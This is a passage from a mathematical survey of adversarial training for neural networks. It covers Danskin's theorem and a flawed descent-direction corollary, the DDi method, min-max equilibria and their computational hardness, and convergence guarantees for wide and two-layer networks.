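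A vector with this property is a *subgradient* of $\phi$. The subgradients form the convex hull of the gradients at the maximisers, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Ilyas and colleagues used this version of the theorem for their Gaussian model, after changing variables to make the loss convex.

A step against a subgradient can raise the loss. But if some $\theta'$ has a lower loss than $\theta$, the inequality gives $u\cdot(\theta'-\theta)<0$, so a small enough step brings the parameters closer to $\theta'$. Convergence proofs for convex problems rely on this decrease in distance. A deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so a step that raises the worst-case loss need not bring the parameters closer to a good solution.

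### An error in the corollary

Mądry and colleagues did not assume convexity. Their Corollary A.2 takes any maximiser $\bar\delta$ and states that, as long as the gradient $h=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\bar\delta,y)$ is not zero, $-h$ is a descent direction for the worst-case loss. In other words, a sufficiently small step against the gradient would always help. Their proof applies Danskin's formula in the direction $h$:

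$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)\ \ge\ h\cdot h=\|h\|^2>0.$$

This shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient. If $\phi$ were differentiable at $\theta$, it would then have to fall in the opposite direction. But a maximum of several functions can have a kink where it rises in both directions. The formula for the opposite direction is

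$$\phi'(\theta;-h)=-\min_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta),$$

which is negative only if $h$ has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximiser. The proof checks only $\bar\delta$.

The argument would be sound for a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) considers the smallest loss over a set of inputs, so Danskin's formula takes a minimum instead of a maximum. The derivative along $-h$ is then at most $-\|h\|^2$, because other minimisers can only lower it.

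Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, pointed out the error and gave a counterexample. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, teaches a very simple one in *Mathematics of Data* (2023). The loss is $\theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$ every perturbation is a maximiser. Choosing $\delta=1$ gives a gradient of 1, so the corollary implies that lowering $\theta$ will reduce the worst-case loss, but lowering $\theta$ by any amount increases it.

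### When two perturbations disagree

In that example, $\theta=0$ is already the best parameter value, so no step could reduce the worst-case loss. The corollary can also fail where such a step exists. Suppose two perturbations, A and B, are tied for the worst loss, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two parameters are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). The table gives the rate at which each loss changes along four steps.

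| Step | Loss at A | Loss at B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against A's gradient: (−1, 0) | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Against B's gradient: (2, −1) | +2 | −5 | +2 |
| Against the average gradient: (0.5, −0.5) | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Against the shortest weighted average: (−0.1, −0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Adversarial training would take one of the first two steps, depending on which perturbation the attack returned, and either would raise the worst-case loss. A step based on the plain average of the gradients also fails to lower it. We can find a step that does by giving A's gradient a weight of $\lambda$ and B's a weight of $1-\lambda$, then choosing $\lambda$ to make the weighted average as short as possible. The average is $(3\lambda-2,\,1-\lambda)$, and its squared length, $10\lambda^2-14\lambda+5$, is smallest at $\lambda=0.7$, where the average is $(0.1, 0.3)$.

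In general, if the shortest vector $v$ in the convex hull of the gradients is nonzero, $-v$ is a descent direction. Moving from $v$ towards any other vector $u$ in the hull can't reduce the length, so $v\cdot(u-v)\ge0$, or $v\cdot u\ge\|v\|^2$. A step along $-v$ therefore lowers the loss at every maximiser at a rate of at least $\|v\|^2$, which is 0.1 in the example. No other direction of the same length lowers the worst-case loss faster. Because $v$ is a weighted average of the gradients, their largest slope along any direction $d$ is at least $v\cdot d$, and among vectors of that length $v\cdot d$ is smallest at $d=-v$. If $v$ is zero, no descent direction exists and $\theta$ is a stationary point.

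### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues turned this into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi):

1. Run the attack $M$ times on the current network to get $M$ adversarial examples.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to the parameters at each of them.
3. Find the weighted average of these gradients that has the smallest length.
4. Normalise it and take a step in the opposite direction.

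Finding all the maximisers is usually impossible, so DDi can still choose a bad step. With the loss $\theta\delta$ at $\theta=0$, PGD returns its random starting point because the loss is flat in $\delta$. The perturbations must include both signs for DDi to detect that no step will help. With ten perturbations, the chance that they all have the same sign is $2\times0.5^{10}$, or about 0.2%. With one perturbation, DDi always takes a harmful step. Each extra perturbation requires another attack and gradient, so DDi needs much more computation than ordinary adversarial training.

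On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues first compared DDi with PGD training on networks that met the theorem's smoothness condition. The networks used smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs and had no batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and spread over the current batch of images. DDi increased robustness faster early in training and was more stable than PGD.

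For networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and the paper says that current theory cannot explain this. In the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher describes an ablation that put back batch normalisation, ReLUs and momentum, which the theory does not cover. (Besides complicating the gradient, batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, so the inner maximisation no longer splits into a separate problem for each image.) Cevher concludes that the lack of a descent direction does not seem to matter in practice.

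A later test on text also failed to support DDi's choice of direction. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on film reviews with several methods and measured its accuracy under the same word-swapping attack as before. Accuracy was 19.9% after ordinary PGD training and 56.5% after DDi training. But PGD training reached 58.0% once they added DDi's gradient normalisation, so they attributed the improvement to normalisation and the extreme confidence it causes, not to real robustness. They tested only text classifiers, so this doesn't show that the early gains on CIFAR-10 had the same cause.

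### Why ties are rare, and why near ties are not

A defender of the corollary can reply that the counterexamples involve exceptional parameter values. Danskin's theorem also implies that $\phi$ is locally Lipschitz (its slope is bounded near each point), so $\phi$ is differentiable everywhere except on a set of volume zero.

At a point where $\phi$ is differentiable, every maximiser gives the same gradient. If $\delta^*$ is any maximiser at $\theta$, the difference $\phi(\theta')-g(\theta',\delta^*)$ is never negative as $\theta'$ varies, and it is zero at $\theta'=\theta$. Its gradient there is therefore zero, so $\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) proves a theorem of this kind by extending a result of the economists Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal from one parameter to many. The corollary is therefore true at almost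 every parameter value, provided that the other conditions hold and the attack finds an exact maximiser.

Training may still spend much of its time close to the exceptions, because minimising a maximum tends to produce ties. In Cevher's example the only tie is at the minimum. Near a tie the negative gradient is a descent direction, but only very short steps are guaranteed to lower the worst-case loss. Suppose the losses at A and B are $\theta_1$ and $-2\theta_1+\theta_2$, which have the gradients used above, and training starts at (0.01, 0). The losses there are 0.01 and −0.02, so A is the only maximiser. A step of 0.01 against its gradient lowers the worst-case loss to 0, but a step of 0.1 raises it to 0.18.

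Suppose a rival perturbation's loss is $c$ below the maximum, and the step raises that loss at a rate $r$. To first order, the step raises the worst-case loss whenever its size exceeds $c/r$, which is 0.03/2 = 0.015 in this example. With a fixed step size, a near tie therefore causes the same problem as an exact tie.

Repeated steps can still make progress. Suppose ordinary adversarial training starts at the tie (0, 0), takes steps of 0.1 times the gradient, and always uses the perturbation with the larger loss, choosing A if the losses are equal. The first step raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.2, but after ten steps the parameters are at (−0.1, −0.3), where the loss is −0.1. Seven of those steps were against A's gradient and three against B's, the same 70:30 weights that give the shortest average. The net movement is therefore in DDi's direction, although training never computed that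 direction. This example is convex, however. The next section considers whether repeated steps make progress on a deep network.

Near ties seem to be common in trained networks. The restarts of Mądry and colleagues ended at distant maxima with similar losses, and Cevher reports the same pattern in a talk. These results are evidence of near ties, not exact ones. Near ties do harm only if the gradients with respect to the parameters conflict, and the results don't settle whether they do, because they cover only the perturbations and their losses.

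In one part of the network the gradients can't conflict. The last layer multiplies a vector of features $z$ by a weight matrix to get a score for each class. Suppose two perturbations of the same image produce features $z$ and $z'$ and class probabilities $p$ and $q$, and let $y$ be the correct class. For the cross-entropy loss, the inner product of the two gradients with respect to the last layer's weights is

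$$\Big[(1-p_y)(1-q_y)+\sum_{k\ne y}p_kq_k\Big]\,(z\cdot z').$$

The bracket is always positive, and $z\cdot z'$ can't be negative if the features come from ReLUs. Lowering the loss at one perturbation by changing these weights therefore never raises it at the other, at least for small steps. Earlier layers have no such guarantee, but this agreement may partly explain why the flawed corollary causes so little trouble in practice.

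### Maxima at the kinks of a ReLU network

ReLU networks don't meet the theorem's smoothness condition because they have kinks. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will never encounter these kinks because they have measure zero. Their argument would be convincing if the perturbed inputs were random, but an adversary chooses them to maximise the loss, and a maximum can lie exactly on a kink.

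Take the loss $\theta-2|\delta-\theta|$, with $\theta$ and $\delta$ between −1 and 1. (Two ReLUs are enough to compute the absolute value.) For every $\theta$ the worst perturbation is $\delta=\theta$, where the loss has a kink. The worst-case loss is $\theta$, with a slope of 1, so training should lower $\theta$. If an attack returns a $\delta$ slightly above $\theta$, the gradient in $\theta$ is 3, which has the right sign. If it returns a $\delta$ slightly below $\theta$, the gradient is −1, and a gradient descent step raises the worst-case loss. At $\theta=0.5$, for example, an attack that returns $\delta=0.49$ reaches a loss of 0.48, close to the true maximum of 0.5, but the gradient there has the wrong sign.

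Maxima like this are not unusual. As long as no ReLU changes state, a ReLU network is linear in its input and the cross-entropy loss is convex in $\delta$. The maximum of a convex function over a region with flat sides is always at one of its corners. At a corner, each pixel is at the end of its permitted range unless a ReLU at its switching point provides the constraint instead. So if 50 pixels are strictly inside their ranges at an isolated maximum, at least 50 ReLUs must be at their switching points. The measure-zero argument therefore works only when the worst perturbation changes every pixel as far as allowed.

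The same toy loss may help explain why DDi struggles with ReLUs. If DDi's attacks stop on both sides of the kink, they return gradients of 3 and −1. The shortest weighted average of these is zero, so DDi would find no direction to move in, although lowering $\theta$ would reduce the worst-case loss. Ordinary adversarial training does better if PGD stops equally often on each side, because its gradients then average to the correct value, 1. However, one toy loss doesn't show that this happens in real networks.

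Liang and colleagues use a general version of Danskin's theorem for non-differentiable losses, which replaces the gradient with a subdifferential, a set built from the gradients at nearby parameter values. In the example, the subdifferential of the loss at the worst perturbation contains every number from −1 to 3, but only one of them is the true slope. The general version also requires at least one exactly optimal perturbation.

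### Perturbations that are only close to the worst

PGD is not guaranteed to find an exact maximiser. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that Danskin's theorem therefore does not strictly apply, although adversarial training seems to work well in practice. How much an inexact attack matters depends on whether the loss is convex in the parameters.

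If it is, the attack only has to find a perturbation $\hat\delta$ whose loss is close to the maximum. Suppose its loss is within $\eta$ of the worst, and let $u$ be the gradient there. Then

$$\phi(\theta')\ge g(\theta',\hat\delta)\ge g(\theta,\hat\delta)+u\cdot(\theta'-\theta)\ge\phi(\theta)-\eta+u\cdot(\theta'-\theta),$$

so $u$ satisfies the subgradient inequality with an error of at most $\eta$.

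Without convexity, we can infer little about the gradient from a loss close to the maximum. The perturbation itself has to be close to a maximiser. If the gradient in $\theta$ changes by at most $K$ times the distance between perturbations, and $\hat\delta$ is within $\rho$ of a unique maximiser with gradient $u^*$, then the gradient $u$ at $\hat\delta$ satisfies $\|u-u^*\|\le K\rho$. In that case, $-u$ is a descent direction if $K\rho<\|u^*\|$. But the maxima that PGD finds on trained networks are far apart, so a loss close to the maximum does not imply a small $\rho$. With ReLUs, there may be no finite $K$.

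Liang and colleagues describe a ReLU example in which the perturbation is a stationary point but not the maximum. The gradient in the parameters is zero there, so training can't proceed. The one-pixel loss from the previous section behaves in the same way when its coefficients become parameters:

$$f(d)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d)+b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-d-0.5),\qquad a=1,\ b=4.$$

The worst-case loss is 2, at $d=-1$. Reducing it requires a lower $b$, but most PGD runs don't lead to that change:

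| Where PGD starts | Share of starts | Where it ends | Gradient in $(a,b)$ | Effect of a small training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and −0.5 | 25% | −1 | (0, 0.5) | Worst-case loss falls |
| Between −0.5 and 0 | 25% | Does not move | (0, 0) | Nothing changes |
| Between 0 and 1 | 50% | 1 | (1, 0) | $a$ falls, but the worst-case loss stays at 2 |

Random starts help in this case, because training eventually uses the right perturbation and no step raises the worst-case loss. When perturbations share parameters, a step can raise it. If B has a slightly higher loss than A in the earlier example but the attack returns A, the step lowers the loss at A and raises the worst-case loss at a rate of 2.

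Mądry and colleagues tried to extend the theorem's guarantee to local maxima by considering a smaller perturbation set. If PGD stops at a local maximum, some smaller set $S'$ contains it and has no point with a higher loss. Danskin's theorem applies to the worst-case loss over $S'$, and they concluded that the negative gradient at the local maximum is a descent direction for that loss. They argued that if the perturbation fools the network, a gradient descent step will therefore reduce the loss at that adversarial example and make progress towards a robust model.

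The first part is correct if the local maximum is the only maximiser in $S'$ and the loss is smooth there. But a lower worst-case loss over $S'$ doesn't imply a lower one over $S$. When PGD ends at $d=1$ in the table, $S'$ could be the interval from 0 to 1. The training step lowers the largest loss in that interval but leaves the largest loss over $S$ at 2. The next attack may also end at a different point, with a different $S'$, and the training step that follows may undo the earlier reduction.

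The argument allows $S'$ to contain only the perturbation that the attack found. In that case, it shows only that a small gradient step lowers the loss on the input used to compute the gradient, which is true of any input, including one with random noise added. The argument would justify FGSM training equally well, although networks trained that way can fail completely under PGD.

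## Whether alternating attack and training converges

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the network and updating its parameters, and each new attack may undo the progress of the last update. In the classical theory of such procedures, the goal is a saddle point, where neither the attacker nor the trainer can gain by changing their choice alone. Adversarial training aims only for a low worst-case loss, and the most robust parameters need not belong to a saddle point.

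### When a saddle point exists

The order of the moves matters. If a learner wants $f(\theta,\delta)$ to be small and an adversary wants it to be large, then

$$\max_\delta\min_\theta f(\theta,\delta)\ \le\ \min_\theta\max_\delta f(\theta,\delta),$$

because any particular $\theta'$ and $\delta'$ satisfy $\min_\theta f(\theta,\delta')\le f(\theta',\delta')\le\max_\delta f(\theta',\delta)$. The learner moves last on the left and the adversary moves last on the right, as in adversarial training. If both optima exist, there is a saddle point exactly when the two sides are equal.

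Von Neumann proved in 1928 that $\min_\theta \max_\delta f(\theta, \delta)$ and $\max_\delta \min_\theta f(\theta, \delta)$ are equal when $f$ is linear in each argument. Sion extended the theorem in 1958 to functions that are convex in $\theta$ and concave in $\delta$, under regularity conditions (recounted in Li, Tian and colleagues, 2021, *Complexity Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Min-Max Optimization*). These conditions are met if $f$ is continuous and the sets of choices for $\theta$ and $\delta$ are both convex and compact.

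Take the loss $(t-d)^2$, where the learner chooses $t$ and the adversary chooses $d$, both between −1 and 1. An adversary who moves last picks the end farther from $t$, so the loss is $(1+|t|)^2$ and the learner does best with $t=0$, for a loss of 1. A learner who moves last sets $t=d$, for a loss of 0. The two values differ, so there is no saddle point. The loss is convex in $t$, as the theorem requires, but it is also convex in $d$. (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, use the same function on the interval from 0 to 1 as their example.)

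The two values are equal again if the adversary may randomise. When $d$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected loss is $\tfrac12(t-1)^2+\tfrac12(t+1)^2=t^2+1$. The learner still does best with $t=0$, and the loss is 1 whoever moves last. Randomising always removes the need for concavity, because the expected loss is linear in the adversary's probabilities, but it doesn't remove the need for convexity in $\theta$. A deep network's loss isn't convex in $\theta$, so the learner would have to randomise too, by drawing a network at random from a collection.

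### Small steps and complete replies

Alternating steps can find the best $t$ even without randomising. Suppose the attack always returns the worst $d$ and training moves $t$ by 0.1 times the gradient. Starting from 0.5, $t$ goes to 0.2, −0.04, 0.17 and −0.07, and ends up alternating between about 0.11 and −0.11, where the worst-case loss is 1.23. With steps a tenth as large, it alternates between about 0.01 and −0.01, and the loss is 1.02. If the step size shrinks slowly towards zero, $t$ converges to 0. The perturbation keeps switching between +1 and −1, taking each value half the time, like the random adversary's.

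This works because the worst-case loss $\phi(t)=(1+|t|)^2$ is convex. In general, let $\theta^*$ minimise a convex worst-case loss $\phi$, and let $u_k$ be the gradient at the worst perturbation in round $k$, with length at most $G$. After a step of size $\alpha$, the subgradient inequality gives

$$\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta^*\|^2\le\|\theta_k-\theta^*\|^2-2\alpha\big(\phi(\theta_k)-\phi(\theta^*)\big)+\alpha^2G^2.$$

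Summing this over $T$ rounds shows that the average of $\phi(\theta_k)-\phi(\theta^*)$ is at most $D^2/(2\alpha T)+\alpha G^2/2$, where $D$ is the initial distance to $\theta^*$. The best fixed step size makes this bound $DG/\sqrt T$. The loss doesn't have to be concave in the perturbation, but the attack must find the maximum.

The size of the learner's moves matters. If the learner instead minimises the loss completely for the current $d$, then $t$ jumps to $d$, the adversary moves $d$ to the other end, and $t$ follows. As a result, $t$ alternates between −1 and 1 forever, with a worst-case loss of 4, the highest possible.

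Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that linear classifiers can fail in the same way. Their learner trains a support vector machine to completion on the perturbed data in each round. In the earlier example with measurements A and B, B has a mean of 0.1 for the positive class, and the adversary can shift it by 0.2. If B has a positive weight, the adversary moves its mean to −0.1, and the next classifier gives B a negative or zero weight. If that weight is negative, the adversary moves the mean to 0.3, and B becomes a better predictor than it was on clean data. With enough features like B and a large enough regularisation parameter, the weights never converge.

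A robust equilibrium still exists. In it, the adversary shifts B by exactly 0.1, which makes its mean zero for both classes, and the classifier gives B no weight. Balcan and colleagues showed that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives zero weight to every feature whose mean the adversary can shift to zero. Substituting the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimising the result also gives these features zero weight. On synthetic data, however, alternating training produced a classifier with perfect accuracy on clean inputs and zero robust accuracy.

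Their theorem doesn't cover adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practise it, with one parameter step per attack. A linear classifier's worst-case hinge loss is convex, so the bound above applies and training with small steps succeeds. The theorem shows the risk of fitting one batch of adversarial examples too thoroughly before attacking again.

### Why equilibria are hard to find

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that for losses that are neither convex in $\theta$ nor concave in $\delta$, even deciding whether an approximate saddle point exists is NP-hard. They therefore studied *local equilibria*, where a short move in $\theta$ alone can lower the loss only slightly and a short move in $\delta$ alone can raise it only slightly. If the loss is smooth and the distance is short enough, a local equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

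PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its standard problem is set in a huge network of one-way roads, where each junction has at most one road in and one road out, and short programs compute the next and previous junctions from a junction's label. You start at a junction with a road out but no road in. The route must end somewhere because there are finitely many junctions, and the task is to find that end or either end of another route. With 100-bit labels there can be about $10^{30}$ junctions, and walking the whole route at a billion junctions per second could take 40 trillion years. PPAD contains every problem that a fast procedure can translate into this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a fast method for any PPAD-hard problem.

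Minimisation is much easier than min-max optimisation because gradient descent lowers the loss at each step. When one side descends and the other ascends, there is no such measure of progress. For the loss $xy$, with $x$ minimising and $y$ maximising, simultaneous steps of size $\alpha$ multiply the squared distance from the saddle point at (0, 0) by $1+\alpha^2$, so $(x, y)$ spirals outwards. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that any method that uses only the values and gradients of the loss can need exponentially many evaluations to find a local equilibrium.

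Their proof used constraints that make the adversary's permitted choices depend on the learner's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) gave a simpler proof that works even if the loss is quadratic in one side's choice and linear in the other's. But in adversarial training, the limit on the perturbation doesn't depend on the parameters. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) extended the hardness result to separate constraints.

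The older proofs used the joint constraint to keep the two choices nearly equal. Payoffs alone can't do this because the two sides have opposite goals, so if one copies the other's choice, the other gains by moving away from it. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead combined two PPAD-hard problems so that every equilibrium solves at least one of them. The table shows how hard it is to find an approximate local equilibrium.

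| Loss | Separate constraints | Joint constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Convex in $\theta$, concave in $\delta$ | Easy | Easy |
| Non-convex in $\theta$, concave in $\delta$ | Easy | PPAD-hard |
| Non-convex in $\theta$, non-concave in $\delta$ | PPAD-hard since 2026 | PPAD-hard |

Deep networks belong in the bottom row, under separate constraints. However, training needs a low point of the worst-case loss $\phi$, or at least a stationary one, rather than a local equilibrium. With the loss $(t-d)^2$, the pair $t=d=0.7$ is a local equilibrium because the loss and both gradients are zero, and the adversary gains only 0.0001 by moving 0.01. Yet the worst-case loss at $t=0.7$ is 2.89. The best parameter, $t=0$, is not in equilibrium with either of its worst perturbations, because the learner could lower the loss by moving towards the current $d$. The PPAD results don't show that a low or stationary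 point of $\phi$ is hard to find. The attack can make it hard, since computing $\phi$ even once is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

### Stationary points of the worst-case loss

If an attack did come close to the maximum every time, repeated steps would make progress even without convexity. Suppose that for every fixed perturbation the gradient in $\theta$ changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the parameters move. Adding $\tfrac\beta2\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss then makes it convex in $\theta$ for each perturbation, so $\phi(\theta)+\tfrac\beta2\|\theta\|^2$ is a maximum of convex functions and is convex too. A function with this property is called *weakly convex*. If the attack's loss is within $\eta$ of the maximum and $u$ is the gradient there, then

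$$\phi(\theta')\ \ge\ \phi(\theta)-\eta+u\cdot(\theta'-\theta)-\tfrac\beta2\|\theta'-\theta\|^2.$$

The size of $u$ is a poor measure of progress. In the toy example it is at least 2 everywhere except at the minimum, however close $t$ comes. Researchers instead use a smoothed version of $\phi$, its Moreau envelope:

$$\Phi(\theta)=\min_z\big[\phi(z)+\beta\|z-\theta\|^2\big],\qquad\nabla\Phi(\theta)=2\beta(\theta-z),$$

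where $z$ in the second formula is the minimiser. If $\nabla\Phi(\theta)$ has length $\tau$, then $z$ is only $\tau/(2\beta)$ away from $\theta$, and $\phi$ has a generalised gradient of length at most $\tau$ at $z$. A small $\tau$ therefore means that a nearly stationary point is close.

The function in square brackets curves upwards at a rate of at least $\beta$, so $\phi(\theta)\ge\phi(z)+\tfrac{3\beta}2\|z-\theta\|^2$. Combining this with the previous inequality at $\theta'=z$ gives $u\cdot(z-\theta)\le\eta-\|\nabla\Phi(\theta)\|^2/(4\beta)$. After a step to $\theta-\alpha u$, the old $z$ is still a candidate for the minimum, and therefore

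$$\Phi(\theta-\alpha u)\le\Phi(\theta)+2\alpha\beta\,u\cdot(z-\theta)+\alpha^2\beta G^2\le\Phi(\theta)-\tfrac\alpha2\|\nabla\Phi(\theta)\|^2+2\alpha\beta\eta+\alpha^2\beta G^2.$$

Over $T$ steps, the average of $\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$ is at most

$$\frac{2\Delta}{\alpha T}+2\alpha\beta G^2+4\beta\eta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the initial value of $\Phi$ minus the minimum of $\phi$. More steps of a smaller size make the first two terms as small as we like. Ties between perturbations cause no lasting trouble, although single steps may still raise the worst-case loss. But an attack that keeps falling short by $\eta$ leaves an error of $4\beta\eta$ that further training can't remove.

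Concavity in the perturbation would make $\eta$ small, because gradient ascent would then find the maximum. The strongest results assume *strong concavity*, meaning the loss curves downwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, so the worst perturbation is unique. If $\beta$ also bounds the other changes in the gradient, the worst perturbation moves at most $\kappa=\beta/\mu$ times as far as the parameters, so $\phi$ has no kinks and its gradient changes at a rate of at most $(\kappa+1)\beta$.

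The table shows how many gradient evaluations a method needs in the worst case to reach a tolerance of $\tau$, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Inner problem | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | $\tau^{-2}$ | $\tau^{-4}$ |
| Strongly concave | $\sqrt\kappa\,\tau^{-2}$ | At least $\kappa^{1/3}\tau^{-4}$ |
| Concave | $\tau^{-3}$ | $\tau^{-6}$ |

Li and colleagues proved the lower bounds for strongly concave problems, and an existing algorithm matches the bound for exact gradients. For problems that are only concave, Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) showed in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* that the best known methods are essentially optimal. With noisy gradients, halving the tolerance multiplies the work by 64, compared with 16 in ordinary training. These bounds apply to methods that compute their steps from previously evaluated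 gradients, which includes most methods in use.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, applied this kind of analysis to image classifiers. They measured how far an attack is from finishing by

$$c=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\delta\cdot g,$$

where $g$ is the input gradient at the perturbed input. This is the most that the linearised loss could still gain within the permitted set. For $g=(2,-1)$, $\varepsilon=0.3$ and $\delta=(0.3,\,0.1)$ it is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and it falls to zero at $\delta=(0.3,-0.3)$.

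On its own, $c=0$ means only that the attack has reached a stationary point. Under strong concavity, the squared distance to the true maximiser is at most $c/\mu$, so the parameter gradient is also nearly correct when $c$ is small. Wang and colleagues proved that training then approaches a stationary point of the worst-case loss, up to an error proportional to the largest $c$ they allow.

They assume strong concavity over the whole perturbation ball, which is impossible for a ReLU network with cross-entropy, because that loss is convex in the perturbation as long as no ReLU changes state. The many distant maxima that Mądry and colleagues found also rule it out. (Subtracting a penalty on the size of the perturbation can make a smooth loss strongly concave, as a later section explains.)

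Their experiments also don't match the theorem closely. The error bound improves as the attack improves, yet using weak attacks early in training gave better final results. With a schedule that gradually lowered the permitted $c$, a large CIFAR-10 network reached 48.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 85.0% compared with 87.3%.

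### Very wide networks

A stationary point can still have a high loss, as when the small networks trained by Mądry and colleagues predicted one class for every input. Guarantees of a low loss exist for networks with extremely wide layers. Such a network can fit its training data with tiny changes to its initial weights. When the changes are this small, its output is almost linear in the weights, so the loss is almost convex.

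Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, combined this fact with the convex argument above. Let $f_k(\theta)$ be the average loss on the perturbed inputs from round $k$. No attack can exceed the worst case, so $f_k(\theta^*)\le\phi(\theta^*)$, where $\theta^*$ is now the most robust setting near the initial weights. The same sum over rounds then gives

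$$\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^Tf_k(\theta_k)\ \le\ \phi(\theta^*)+\frac{D^2}{2\alpha T}+\frac{\alpha G^2}2,$$

plus a small error because the network is not exactly linear. This holds for any attack, even a useless one. But the left-hand side is the loss under the attack used in training, not the worst-case loss. If the attack returns every image unchanged, the theorem guarantees only a low loss on clean images.

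The required width is far beyond any real network. It is of order $R^9H^{16}/\tau^7$, where $H$ is the number of hidden layers, $\tau$ is the tolerance and $R$ is the limit on how far the weights may move. With $H=10$, $\tau=0.1$ and $R=1$, that is $10^{23}$ units per layer, ignoring constants.

The bound is useful only if a robust network exists near the initial weights. Gao and colleagues proved that one exists, but their proof needs a width exponential in the input dimension. For two-layer ReLU networks and inputs of length 1, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) proved in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* that a width polynomial in the input dimension and in $(n/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$ is enough. Here $n$ is the number of examples and $\gamma=s(s-2\rho)$ for inputs at least $s$ apart and perturbations of length up to $\rho$.

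With 50,000 examples, $\tau=0.1$ and $\rho=0.05$, the quantity $(n/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$ is about two million if all inputs are at least 1 apart, but about $10^{95}$ if the closest pair is 0.3 apart. In a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images, Zhang and colleagues found that very few had a close neighbour, and they suggest leaving such images out and counting them as errors. Their final guarantee still covers only the attack used in training.

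Some extra size seems necessary. Gao and colleagues measured capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A family that can robustly fit any $n$ well-separated inputs with any labels needs a VC dimension of order $nd$, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. Order $n\log n$ is enough for ordinary fitting. Real data sets don't have arbitrary labels, so they may need less.

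### Two-layer networks of any width

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2023), Mianjy and Arora avoided the width requirement and also proved that the attack succeeds. They changed the loss that the attack maximises from $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ to $-\ln(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the margin. Both losses rise as the margin falls, but the new one is steep where the original is flat (at a margin of 2, the slopes are 0.88 and 0.12 in absolute value), so its gradient does not shrink towards zero when the margin is large.

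The networks use leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope instead of a zero slope when the input is negative. The data must be linearly separable with a margin $\gamma$ larger than the perturbation limit $\nu$. The number of training steps grows in proportion to $1/(\gamma-\nu)^2$, so a limit of 80% of the margin requires about 25 times as many steps as a very small limit. In general, the theorem covers only inputs where some perturbation makes the network wrong by more than a certain amount. A smaller initial scale for the output weights reduces that amount.

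Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that a linear classifier could already be robust on data like these, so a neural network isn't necessary. Photographs of cats and dogs, by contrast, are not linearly separable by their pixel values.

### Exact convex training for one hidden layer

In 2020, Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen found an exact convex form of ordinary training for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs. Each hidden unit is on for some inputs and off for the others, and there are only finitely many such patterns. Let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every input where pattern $i$ is on. All units with pattern $i$ and positive output weights merge into one vector $v_i$, and those with negative output weights merge into $u_i$. The outputs on the training set are then

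$$\sum_iD_iX(v_i-u_i),$$

which is linear in the unknowns. Linear inequalities ensure that $v_i$ and $u_i$ really have pattern $i$, and the usual penalty on squared weights becomes a penalty on $\|v_i\|+\|u_i\|$. With a convex loss the whole problem is convex, and for a wide enough network its minimum equals that of the original problem.

A robust version also requires every unit to keep its state across the perturbation ball. For an input $x$ where pattern $i$ is on, this means $x\cdot v_i\ge\varepsilon\|v_i\|_*$. The network is then linear on the ball around each training input, so the dual norm gives its exact worst-case loss. This requirement excludes some networks, possibly including the most robust one.

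The method requires a lot of computation because there are so many patterns. With $n$ inputs that form a matrix of rank $r$, there can be up to $2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$ of them, which is about 3.8 trillion for 100 examples with 10 features each. Solvers can use a random sample of the patterns, but this removes the guarantee of a global optimum.

### What networks in use satisfy

| Guarantee | Main conditions | Networks in use |
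|---|---|---|
| Small steps find the best parameters | Loss convex in $\theta$, exact attack | Not convex |
| Steps reach a nearly stationary point | Loss smooth in $\theta$, attack always near the maximum | Smooth without ReLUs, attack unproven |
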